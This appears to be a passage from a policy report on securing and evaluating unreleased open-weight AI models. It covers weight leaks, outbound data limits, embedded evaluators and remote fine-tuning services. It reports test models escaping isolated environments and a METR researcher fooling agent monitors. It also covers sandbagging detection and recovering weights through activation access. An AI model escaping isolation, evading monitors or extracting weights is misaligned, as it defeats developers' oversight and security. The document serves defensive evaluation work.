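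Anthropic found these runs in July after a review of 141,006 transcripts. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic later identified a fourth incident from January. Neither company had noticed the open connection before the review, and the two victims Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The test machines were separate from Anthropic's sensitive systems, and Claude did not try to copy itself out. But an evaluator who keeps weights on a supposedly isolated machine relies on the same kind of configuration that failed here. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Evaluators who test a model's hacking skills therefore need to treat it as a possible intruder and keep its weights where it can't reach them.

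An evaluator may also work for several developers at once. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that incidents at all three companies involved one testing firm. If such a firm held each client's weights, a single security weakness could expose all of them.

An evaluator that rents computing power to test a copy of a model also risks a breach through its supplier, however careful its own staff are. Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models for others, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research machines, used it to reach those machines, and ran their own software on them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists datasets and other AI-related data among what the criminals reached, but doesn't mention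 weights.

### Theft by a state

A foreign intelligence service can combine all these methods. It can recruit an employee, steal a password, exploit an unknown software flaw, or attack a supplier, and it can spend months doing so. Tlaie and Farrell name nation-states among the main threats to remote evaluation and recommend matching safeguards to an attacker's resources and intentions. A state would have good reason to keep a theft secret, so a developer might still be debating whether to publish a model without knowing that a foreign government already had it.

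The standard work on defending weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND. It catalogues 38 ways of attacking weights and defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Its recommendations to developers include keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and limiting how many people can access the weights.

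Sending an evaluator a copy of the weights works against this advice, because it adds another place to defend and gives more people access. A determined attacker will target the weaker place. If the developer can resist a state but the evaluator can resist only ordinary criminals, a state could steal the weights from the evaluator.

### The RUSI risk categories and matrix

Hurel and colleagues sort the risks of outside access into seven categories:

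- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model.
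- Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out through a mistake.
- Credential compromise: someone uses an evaluator's login details.
- Access persistence: access continues after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

They add weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible result of the others. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both count as model theft in the sense that people obtained working copies without permission, although the recipients may not have seen it as theft.

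Their matrix rates each kind of access against each category. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that it helps in a meaningful way, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are the ratings that matter most for weights:

| Type of access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
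|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Not rated | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access to the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Reading internals has a high theft rating because it includes reading the weights, and anyone who can read them all can copy them. But the same row covers reading activations, so an evaluator who sees a few activations through an interface gets the same rating as one who can open the weight files. This makes the matrix imprecise for choosing between access routes, some of which offer activations without readable weights.

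Querying gets a medium rating mainly because of distillation, though researchers have also recovered part of a commercial model's weights through its query interface. Changing a model's internals is rated medium for theft, but Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest type of access overall because someone could use it to tamper with the model. Tampering matters less before an open-weight release, as long as evaluators fine-tune a separate copy and the developer publishes the original, because a backdoor in a copy that is never released does not harm the public.

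Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on research, reported incidents and expert opinion, not on measured frequencies. They describe the ratings as "merely indicative" and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. A high rating means that a kind of access would greatly help an attacker, not that an attack is likely. Like the rest of the taskforce's work, the matrix covers only closed models and leaves out government regulators. Google, which supported the project, is one of the developers that would use such a framework to decide how much access to give, and a developer has more to lose from a leak than from a shallow evaluation. The paper states that its views aren't necessarily Google's, and the ratings don't look obviously slanted.

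### Controls on people, accounts and contracts

Hurel and colleagues match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Against theft, they recommend screening the evaluator's staff, recording and reviewing sessions, and using environments that block data export. Against stolen credentials, they recommend hardware security keys, giving each account only the permissions it needs, and checking the evaluator's security before granting access. Credentials should expire automatically, and a checklist at the end of the test should catch any accounts still open. Contracts should require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data afterwards.

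They assign the technical controls to developers, most of the others to developers and evaluators jointly, and none to evaluators alone. This seems sensible, since the developer owns the weights and usually has more security staff, but it also gives developers considerable influence over how an evaluation runs.

These measures would have helped unevenly in the known cases. Security keys stop a stranger who has stolen a password, but not an employee who signs in and lets friends use the account, which may be closer to what happened with Mythos. Expiring credentials wouldn't have helped there either, because the access began on the day of the announcement. Contracts can deter people who expect to be caught, but a court can't recover a file once it has spread on BitTorrent. Of these measures, only an environment that blocked exports would have prevented both the LLaMA and the Mistral leaks,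 because the recipients would have had no files to pass on.

### How much an outbound data limit protects

An evaluator needs to get results out of the test environment, so a complete ban on exports isn't practical. A compromise is an outbound data limit, which caps the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It relies on the weights being much larger than test results.

The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the transfer rate. A one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. At the slower rate, at most 324 gigabytes, about a third of the file, could leave during a 30-day test. A thief with a third of the weights couldn't simply run the model, because most of its calculations would be missing.

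Compression weakens this protection. An attacker with access to the weights can quantise them before sending them, which reduces the size of the file without any need to break the limit. For a model with a trillion parameters, the figures are:

| Bits per weight | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second | Largest share that can leave in 30 days at 1 megabit per second |
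|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 16% |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 32% |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 65% |
| 2 | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 23 days | All of it |

The break-even point is about 2.6 bits per weight. Compression that severe usually makes a model less capable, but the Mistral leak showed that a quantised copy can still be valuable. A developer should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, not the size of the file on its disk.

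Smaller models need tighter limits on data transfer. At 1 megabit per second, copying out the largest LLaMA would take 12 days at 16 bits per weight and three days at four bits. The developer also has to count all the data that leaves throughout the model's testing. Three 30-day tests at 1 megabit per second would let out 97% of a one-terabyte file, and so would three evaluators working at the same time with separate allowances.

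The limit would have to be about 15 kilobits per second to stop a thief from taking more than 1% of the four-bit copy in the table over 30 days. At roughly four bytes per token, that still allows nearly 500 tokens of text per second, which is enough for many evaluations but slow for a large one with many runs in parallel.

Raw activations are too large to export in bulk under either limit. If a model produces 10,000 numbers per token at each layer and stores each in 16 bits, one layer's activations for one token take up 20 kilobytes. A limit of 1 megabit per second would let out about six tokens' worth per second, and the stricter limit about one every ten seconds. Evaluators who study activations would have to analyse them inside the protected environment and export only the conclusions.

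A limit of this kind mostly slows a leak down. Someone who uses the full allowance day and night for weeks should be easy to spot, if anyone is watching. The limit doesn't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a drive, and it has to be enforced on equipment that neither the evaluator nor the model can reconfigure. The Irregular incidents show why the developer should also test the limit before the evaluation starts.

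### What a leak costs when publication is planned

A leak may do little harm if the developer is going to publish the weights anyway. If a copy gets out four weeks before publication, malicious users get the model four weeks early. Most evaluations probably don't change a developer's plans, so in most cases this head start is the only harm. Even that may matter very little if people can already download models that are about as capable. The known leaks fit this view fairly well. Mistral's chief executive treated the leak of an old model almost as a joke, and Meta went on to publish later versions of Llama for anyone to download.

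The trouble with this argument is that it assumes the result of the evaluation. Suppose that one evaluation in 20 persuades the developer to withhold the model or retrain it first. In the other 19 cases, a leak costs a few weeks. In the twentieth, it puts a model into circulation that the developer would have held back. The average cost depends almost entirely on that one case, and for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon it could be very large. (The expected loss also depends on how likely a leak is, which varies with the access route.)

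So the argument is reasonable for a model that is clearly weaker than others already available for download. It is much less reasonable for one that would be the world's most capable open model, which is unfortunately also the kind that most needs deep testing.

A leak can also take away time that defenders need. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies first so that they could fix their software before anyone could attack it with a model that strong. Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The developer of an open-weight model with similar skills could give defenders the same head start before releasing the weights. If the weights leaked during that time, attackers would get the model while defenders were still fixing their software.

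The commercial cost is probably smaller. A leak lets competitors study the model early and spoils the launch, but a developer that planned to publish the weights had already accepted that competitors would get them. The loss is greater if the developer meant to publish only a smaller or older model and the evaluator also had access to a better one.

Evaluators may also hold versions that the developer never meant to publish, such as an early checkpoint, a version with safeguards removed, or one they have fine-tuned themselves. These versions differ in how much harm a leak would add. Once the ordinary weights are public, a version that merely lacks refusals saves an attacker only a little retraining. An early checkpoint matters more if the developer responds to the evaluation by removing dangerous knowledge, since the checkpoint would still contain it.

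The most harmful version of a model to leak is one trained to be as dangerous as possible. Someone who stole a model like Wallace and colleagues' biology version of gpt-oss would get the benefit of expert data and technical skill without having either. The evaluator's training data and notes deserve similar protection, because anyone who obtained them could repeat the work on the published model. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data and results high for accidental exposure. An outbound data limit designed to stop a terabyte of weights would still let through a few megabytes of instructions.

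## Testing inside the developer's premises

If evaluators work on the developer's own machines, the developer can give them full use of the model while the weights stay where its security staff already guard them. The drawback is that the developer also controls the building, the computers and the schedule, and it has a lot to lose from a bad result.

### How a visit works

No AI developer seems to have published a full procedure for on-site visits with white-box access, but companies in other industries routinely let auditors see confidential information. Charnock and colleagues list the precautions these companies take, including staff screening, escorts, document review rooms and temporary accounts that expire automatically. A visit to test an unreleased model would probably combine them as follows.

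Before the visit, the developer checks each evaluator's identity and background, and the evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. Both sides agree on which version of the model to test, which operations to allow and how much computing time to reserve. The evaluators send their test questions, training data and software ahead. The developer's security staff check the software for malicious code and install it on machines with no internet connection.

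The evaluators leave their phones and laptops outside and log in to one of the developer's workstations. From there they submit jobs to the cluster of servers that holds the weights. A job might fine-tune the model on 100 examples or compute gradients for an attack. The evaluators can see answers, scores and activations, but their accounts can't open or copy the weight files. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

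When testing ends, the evaluators choose what to take away, such as scores, notes and sample transcripts. Someone at the developer first checks this material for trade secrets, dangerous instructions and anything that could contain weights. The reviewer could also remove an embarrassing finding, so the agreement should state the permitted reasons for removal. The developer then closes the evaluators' accounts and deletes any fine-tuned versions of the model.

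### Supervised rooms, embedded evaluators and developer-run code

Evaluators can work in a supervised room on the developer's premises for a few days. This suits tests they have prepared in advance, such as a gradient-based attack or a comparison of activations on two sets of texts. It is less suited to open-ended work, because evaluators would have no time to follow up a surprising result they found on the last afternoon.

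An embedded evaluator has a desk and a company account for weeks or months. They can fine-tune the model in several ways, test early checkpoints and talk to the people who trained it. This arrangement is the best for detecting deliberate underperformance, because evaluators usually have to try one method, see how the model responds and then choose another.

Alternatively, the evaluators can stay off-site and send code for the developer's staff to run. This works for a fixed set of questions or a fixed fine-tuning recipe. The staff will see the test questions unless the evaluators hide them by technical means. The outside review of gpt-oss in 2025 was a looser version of this arrangement. The reviewers proposed changes to the tests, and OpenAI's researchers decided which ones to make.

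| Arrangement | Tests it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | Prepared fine-tuning runs, gradient-based attacks, probes, editing out refusals | Little time to follow up a result |
| Embedded evaluator | All of these, plus repeated fine-tuning, early checkpoints and checks for sandbagging | Evaluators learn many company secrets and may grow too close to their hosts |
| Developer-run code | Fixed question sets and fixed fine-tuning recipes | Evaluators can't see whether staff ran the code as written |

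### Computing time, software and staff

The rules of a visit can reduce the number of tests as much as a shortage of chips can. Suppose a fine-tuning run and the tests that follow it take six hours on one server. If jobs can run only during the eight hours a day when an escort is present, evaluators can complete ten runs in a ten-day visit, compared with 40 if the server can run day and night. That difference would matter to an evaluator measuring how well a safeguard survives retraining. People's time can also run short, as it did for the blue team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging contest.

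Importing software also causes delays. An evaluator's tools may depend on hundreds of open-source packages, and if the machine has no internet connection, the evaluator has to ask the security staff for each missing one. Developers often run their models on internal software that outside tools don't support. For an open-weight release, the developer has to convert the model to a publicly usable format anyway. If it does this before the visit, the evaluators can bring their usual tools.

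All of this takes up the developer's staff time, and the engineers who know the model best are likely to be busiest just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a dedicated liaison and adopting standard protocols so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every visit from scratch.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Nearly all published cases of evaluators working inside an AI company are from 2026, and most are from Anthropic. Early that year, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher took the place of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, and METR was able to publish this in its *Progress Report March* (2026).

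In a larger assessment from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

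METR published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

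Access to private documents changed what the public learned. Anthropic's August risk report had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just under two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This partial disagreement appeared in the published review even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from it.

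However, Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models for this assessment. It worked from records and interviews. By October, six METR employees had workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). There is still no public account of an outside evaluator fine-tuning an unreleased model on the developer's premises. These cases show that outsiders can work inside a company for months and publish unwelcome conclusions, but they provide little evidence of how well a white-box test would go there.

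### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the idea behind these arrangements in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He asked every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for other companies.

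In November, Amodei proposed putting this into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. A legal requirement would matter because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

The proposal would help with open-weight releases mainly by saving time. A team that already has accounts and working software and knows the cluster could start testing a release candidate the day it was ready. But Amodei's plan focuses on how companies behave while they build models, and its description of the evaluators' job does not require them to retrain a model as an attacker would. Amodei also addressed the plan to frontier companies, so it might not cover a smaller developer that was about to publish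 weights.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

### Source-code review rooms

Courts have dealt with a similar problem for years. In an American patent case, one company may need to read a competitor's source code to find out whether the competitor copied an invention. The federal court for Northern California has a model order for this, under which the owner puts the code on a secured computer with no internet connection, in a secured room. The other side's lawyers and experts may read the code but not copy it, and they can ask for printouts of limited portions. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't record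 or remove anything.

Reviews of this kind can find a great deal if the reviewers have enough time. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a fatal crash, the software engineer Michael Barr and a team of experts spent many months studying Toyota's engine-control code in a guarded room. Barr told the jury in 2013 that defects in the code could make a car accelerate by itself, and the jury found against Toyota. NASA had earlier investigated Toyota's electronics for about ten months and found no electronic cause for such acceleration. Barr testified that NASA had relied on incorrect information from Toyota about how the computer's memory was protected against errors.

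A developer that controls the machines can also spoil a review by accident. In 2024, OpenAI let lawyers for *The New York Times* search its training data on computers it provided. That November, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their saved results, forcing them to redo about a week's work. The lawyers had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change they had requested. Evaluators on a developer's cluster could lose work in the same way, and they probably couldn't delay the launch to make up for it.

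### The Huawei centre

In 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where specialists examined its products for security flaws on behalf of the British government and phone companies. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. A parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and the government then set up an oversight board led by a senior official from its signals intelligence agency.

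The centre found many defects. According to the board's 2019 report, the software for one type of mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. With so many copies, it is very hard to be sure that a known flaw has been fixed everywhere. British officials blamed the defects on poor engineering and didn't believe the Chinese state had planted them.

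Finding problems did not ensure that Huawei fixed them. The board could offer only "limited assurance" in 2018, and a year later it reported no material progress on the problems it had raised. Huawei's build process was also so untidy that the centre couldn't be sure the source code it had read was the code Huawei used to build the software in British networks. In 2020 the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions had disrupted Huawei's chip supply.

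Permanent access, cleared staff and government oversight therefore gave Britain a good understanding of how bad the software was, but much less power to get it improved. An evaluation before an open-weight release would have the same weakness if the developer could release the weights regardless of the findings.

### Whether the developer can shape the tests

The main objection to on-site testing is that the developer has too much influence. It can watch which questions evaluators ask and train the model to handle them. The developer can also take two weeks of a three-week visit to approve a piece of software. It can decline requests for data, as Anthropic was entitled to do in METR's assessment, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

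In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and isn't really independent. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

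The comparison with banks is weaker than Amodei suggests, because bank supervisors have legal powers and METR doesn't. Even legal powers may not be enough. A 2009 review by finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they worked in.

Paying evaluators creates a similar problem. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include independence, which means, among other things, holding no equity in the company they assess. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation work, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from pooled or government funds, and says it is paying directly because neither exists yet.

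It is best to settle the evaluators' rights by contract before the visit. The contract can guarantee a set number of days and computing hours, and the right to fine-tune the model without content restrictions. It can also give the developer a deadline for approving software, extend the visit if the developer misses it, and let evaluators publicly report that the developer refused a request. METR's right to disclose redactions is a modest version of this. It worked in that readers now know how much of the evidence is missing, though they still have to take METR's word for what that evidence shows.

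In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators should try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly on each. This would make it harder for a developer to steer them towards harmless questions. Apollo also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence decisions.

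Independent logs would help settle disputes about what happened. The developer's servers can record every job, and a program can compute a cryptographic hash of the record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, the latest hash covers the whole history. The evaluators copy it into a notebook at the end of each day. If the developer later deletes a failed test, the log's hashes will no longer match the evaluators' copies. The log can't show jobs that the developer never recorded, so evaluators should also keep their own list of the jobs they run.

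None of these measures has been tested against a determined attempt at deception. After reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the review. The record so far comes from a company that invited evaluators in and wanted credit for it, and a reluctant developer could behave differently.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

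A developer could also let evaluators test one model and then publish another. The most likely reason is innocent, since training often continues during testing. Wallace and colleagues, for example, worked on a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss. But a few more days of training can change a model's abilities, so the evaluators' results may not apply to the published version.

A hash can show whether the released weights are the ones the evaluators tested. At the start of a visit, the evaluators run a hashing program on the weight files. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character result however large the files are. Hashing a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. The evaluators include the hash in their report, and after publication anyone can download the model, compute the hash and compare. This check is much easier than the one at the Huawei centre, since nobody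 has to convert the tested files into a different form before release. It is also easier than checking a closed model, whose users never see the files.

The hash changes if the developer splits the files differently or stores the weights in fewer bits, even though the model is nearly the same, so the developer should choose the release format before the test. A hash also doesn't prove that the servers were running the files that the evaluators checked. To test this, evaluators can record the model's token probabilities on a few hundred prompts during the visit and repeat the prompts on the published model. The same weights should give almost identical probabilities, with small differences between types of chip.

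Removing a model's safeguards changes its weights, so the modified version's hash will not match the release candidate's. If the developer supplies the modified version, the evaluators can't tell whether it came from the release candidate or from a weaker model. They can avoid this problem by removing the safeguards themselves, starting from the files they have just hashed.

These comparisons work only after publication, when it is too late to withdraw the model. They still strongly deter cheating, because outsiders can repeat the whole evaluation on the published weights and could expose rigged tests within days. To prevent honest mistakes, the two sides can agree that the developer will publish only files with the recorded hash, and that any later change will trigger a shorter round of tests.

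### Leaks that remain possible

On-site testing leaves no copy of the weights in outside hands. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both came from copies the developers had given to researchers or customers. A visitor could still try to carry weights out on a drive, or exploit a flaw in the cluster to reach restricted files. Software brought in for the tests is also a risk, because an attacker who had tampered with one of its packages could run code close to the weights. Blocking outgoing connections and capping outbound data limit the damage in both cases.

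Embedded evaluators are harder to contain than visitors in a supervised room. Hurel and colleagues advise giving evaluators only the permissions they need, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's call for the same access as a company's most privileged employees. A sensible compromise would let evaluators run any operation on the model and read widely in internal documents but not copy the weight files, which few employees need to do either.

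A cap on data can't stop evaluators from remembering what they have seen. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which all compete with one another. An evaluator who learns at one company why a training method works might accidentally reveal it at the next, perhaps just by asking an unusually well-informed question. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes some precautions. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs, and each evaluation has its own private copy of METR's code. These steps guard well against gossip and careless messages, but they can't stop researchers from revealing what they remember.

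The Northern California court's model order is stricter. It bars lawyers and experts who read a competitor's most sensitive material from helping to write related patent applications until two years after the case ends. AI companies could ask evaluators to wait before working at a competitor, but few people have the right skills, and a long wait would leave some models untested.

This risk is smaller for an open-weight release than for METR's assessment of Anthropic. The model's design and weights will soon be public, so the lasting secrets are mostly about how the developer trained it. Evaluators can run nearly all tests of malicious use without learning those secrets.

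## Remote fine-tuning and inspection without a copy of the weights

An evaluator can retrain a model and examine its internals without visiting the developer or receiving its weights. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and provides an interface that accepts training data and instructions as well as prompts. Companies already sell this kind of access to public models, and an American university runs a free service for researchers. The same technology could work for an unreleased model, but each existing service lacks something needed to test an open-weight release.

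### How remote fine-tuning works

The evaluator prepares and uploads a set of examples and chooses the training settings. The developer's servers run the examples through the model, adjust the weights to make the desired answers more likely, and save the result as a new version. The evaluator then sends test questions to that version. Throughout, the evaluator receives only text, scores and perhaps some training statistics.

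Remote access avoids much of the trouble of a site visit. Evaluators can use their own tools, run jobs overnight without an escort and return to a puzzling result a week later. But the developer can read everything they upload, unless special hardware hides it, and evaluators have to trust that the servers ran their jobs as requested.

### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights, which for a very large model takes up about a terabyte per experiment. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs far less storage.

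A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns. Low-rank adaptation leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer behaves as if its weights were

*W* + *BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. *B* starts out as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only *A* and *B*.

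In GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, *d* and *k* are both 12,288 for the matrices that Hu and colleagues adapted, so each matrix holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4, *B* and *A* together hold 98,304 numbers, which is 1,536 times fewer. Adapting two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers takes about 18.9 million numbers, or about 0.01% of the model. At 16 bits each, they take up about 38 megabytes, close to the 35 that Hu and colleagues report, while the full model takes up 350 gigabytes. A server can therefore hold one copy of the model and a separate small file, called an adapter, for each experiment.

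Low-rank adaptation did as well as full fine-tuning, or better, when GPT-3 and several smaller models were trained on ordinary tasks such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. It probably also works well for bringing out knowledge a model already has, since that can take very little training. It is less certain that a small adapter could teach a model a large body of missing knowledge, such as the biology that OpenAI filtered out of gpt-oss's training data. Raising the rank brings the method closer to full fine-tuning, so evaluators should be able to choose the rank.

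An adapter is far too small for a thief to reconstruct the model from it. However, once the developer publishes *W*, anyone who has the adapter can add it to *W* and get the version that the evaluator trained. If the evaluator trained that version to be dangerous, the adapter is dangerous too. A 35-megabyte adapter can pass through an outbound limit of 1 megabit per second in about five minutes. It is safer to keep adapters on the server and delete them after the test.

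### Tinker and control over training

Tinker is a remote training service from Thinking Machines Lab that works with open-weight models with one billion to more than a trillion parameters. It dropped its waiting list on 12 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025).

The user writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and sends commands to Tinker's servers. One command runs a batch of examples through the model and calculates gradients, and another uses the gradients to update the adapter. Other commands draw answers from the model or save its current state. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes this as full control over the training loop, although the service offers only low-rank adaptation. The company believes low-rank adaptation performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses,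 especially reinforcement learning.

Tinker users choose the data, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the loss function. They can write their own loss function, but according to *TrainingClient*, Thinking Machines' technical reference for these commands, it can use only the log-probabilities of tokens. An evaluator could therefore reward the model for any pattern in its answers, but not for changing how it represents a lie internally. The reference lists no command for reading activations or editing weights by hand. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, Tinker thus offers a white-box feature (custom loss functions) but lacks a grey-box one (reading activations).

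A developer could use a service like this before an open-weight release. In July 2026, Thinking Machines published the weights of its own model, Inkling, and made it available for fine-tuning on Tinker. The weights of a smaller version were to follow "after testing", according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A company in this position could open the fine-tuning service to outside evaluators some weeks before it published the weights. It would have to disable downloads of the weights users have trained, which Tinker normally allows.

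### Activations and gradients through NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers remote access to the internals of large open-weight models. Northeastern University developed it with public funding, and it runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users can examine and modify every step of a model's calculation. Computing time is free for researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator.

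*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, the program researchers use to write their experiments. The researcher writes ordinary code that refers to points inside the model, such as the input to the 16th layer. Before running the code, NNsight converts it into an "intervention graph", a list of operations that specifies where to read values from the model and where to write new ones. The server inserts these operations into the model's calculation and sends back only the values the researcher marked for saving.

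In one example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three of its neurons to a high value. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, which becomes a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The same method can return gradients, train a probe or apply temporary changes to the weights, so it covers most of the white-box tests in this report, including steering a model at several layers at once.

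Running the calculations on the server also helps. An older system called Petals sends a model's intermediate values, or activations, to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. NDIF was much faster than Petals in a test that involved such changes. For an unreleased model, the more important advantage is that activations, which are too bulky for a strict outbound limit, don't have to leave the developer's machines. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes combining server-side calculation with a strict outbound limit for closed models. If users need to download very little, the host can set the limit so low that copying the weights would take many months or years, even with all users' combined bandwidth.

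NDIF does not host closed models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to use the system for such models. By 2021, Anthropic had built Garçon, a tool that let its own researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Garçon ran whatever code its users wrote, so each user needed a separate copy of the model for safety. NDIF's more restricted format lets many users share one copy. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service that uses the same software as NDIF.

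### How internal access can expose weights

NDIF users work with a copy of a model's parameters, so they can't damage the model that others are using. This protection is enough when the weights are public. A developer with secret weights would also have to stop users from reading the copy, which would take more than blocking access to the weight files.

If a layer multiplies its input by *W*, an evaluator who can set that input and read the output can recover *W* one column at a time. An input of 1 followed by zeros returns the first column, an input with the 1 in the second position returns the second column, and so on. For one of the GPT-3 matrices above, 12,288 such inputs would reveal all 151 million weights. The results would fill about 300 megabytes, which would take 40 minutes to transfer at 1 megabit per second. Copying all of GPT-3 at that speed would take about a month.

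So an evaluator with unlimited permission to set and read internal values could slowly copy the model. The developer can protect the weights by returning scores instead of raw activations, limiting how much data leaves in total, and checking for jobs that feed unnatural inputs to one layer after another. These measures should not hinder an honest evaluator, who usually wants a probe's score or the model's answer after a change.

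### Tests that customer fine-tuning blocks

Several companies have let paying customers fine-tune their closed models, but these services are poorly suited to evaluators. OpenAI's service requires at least ten examples, a base model and a choice from a fixed list of training methods. After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including illicit advice and violence. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company blocks use of the model if it gives too many bad answers in any category. An evaluator who removed the model's refusals would therefore lose access to it.

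Other filters act earlier, on the training data. Microsoft's Azure service fails a job if the data contains harmful material above a set severity. Filters can also be unpredictable. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had refused a training file even though its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples.

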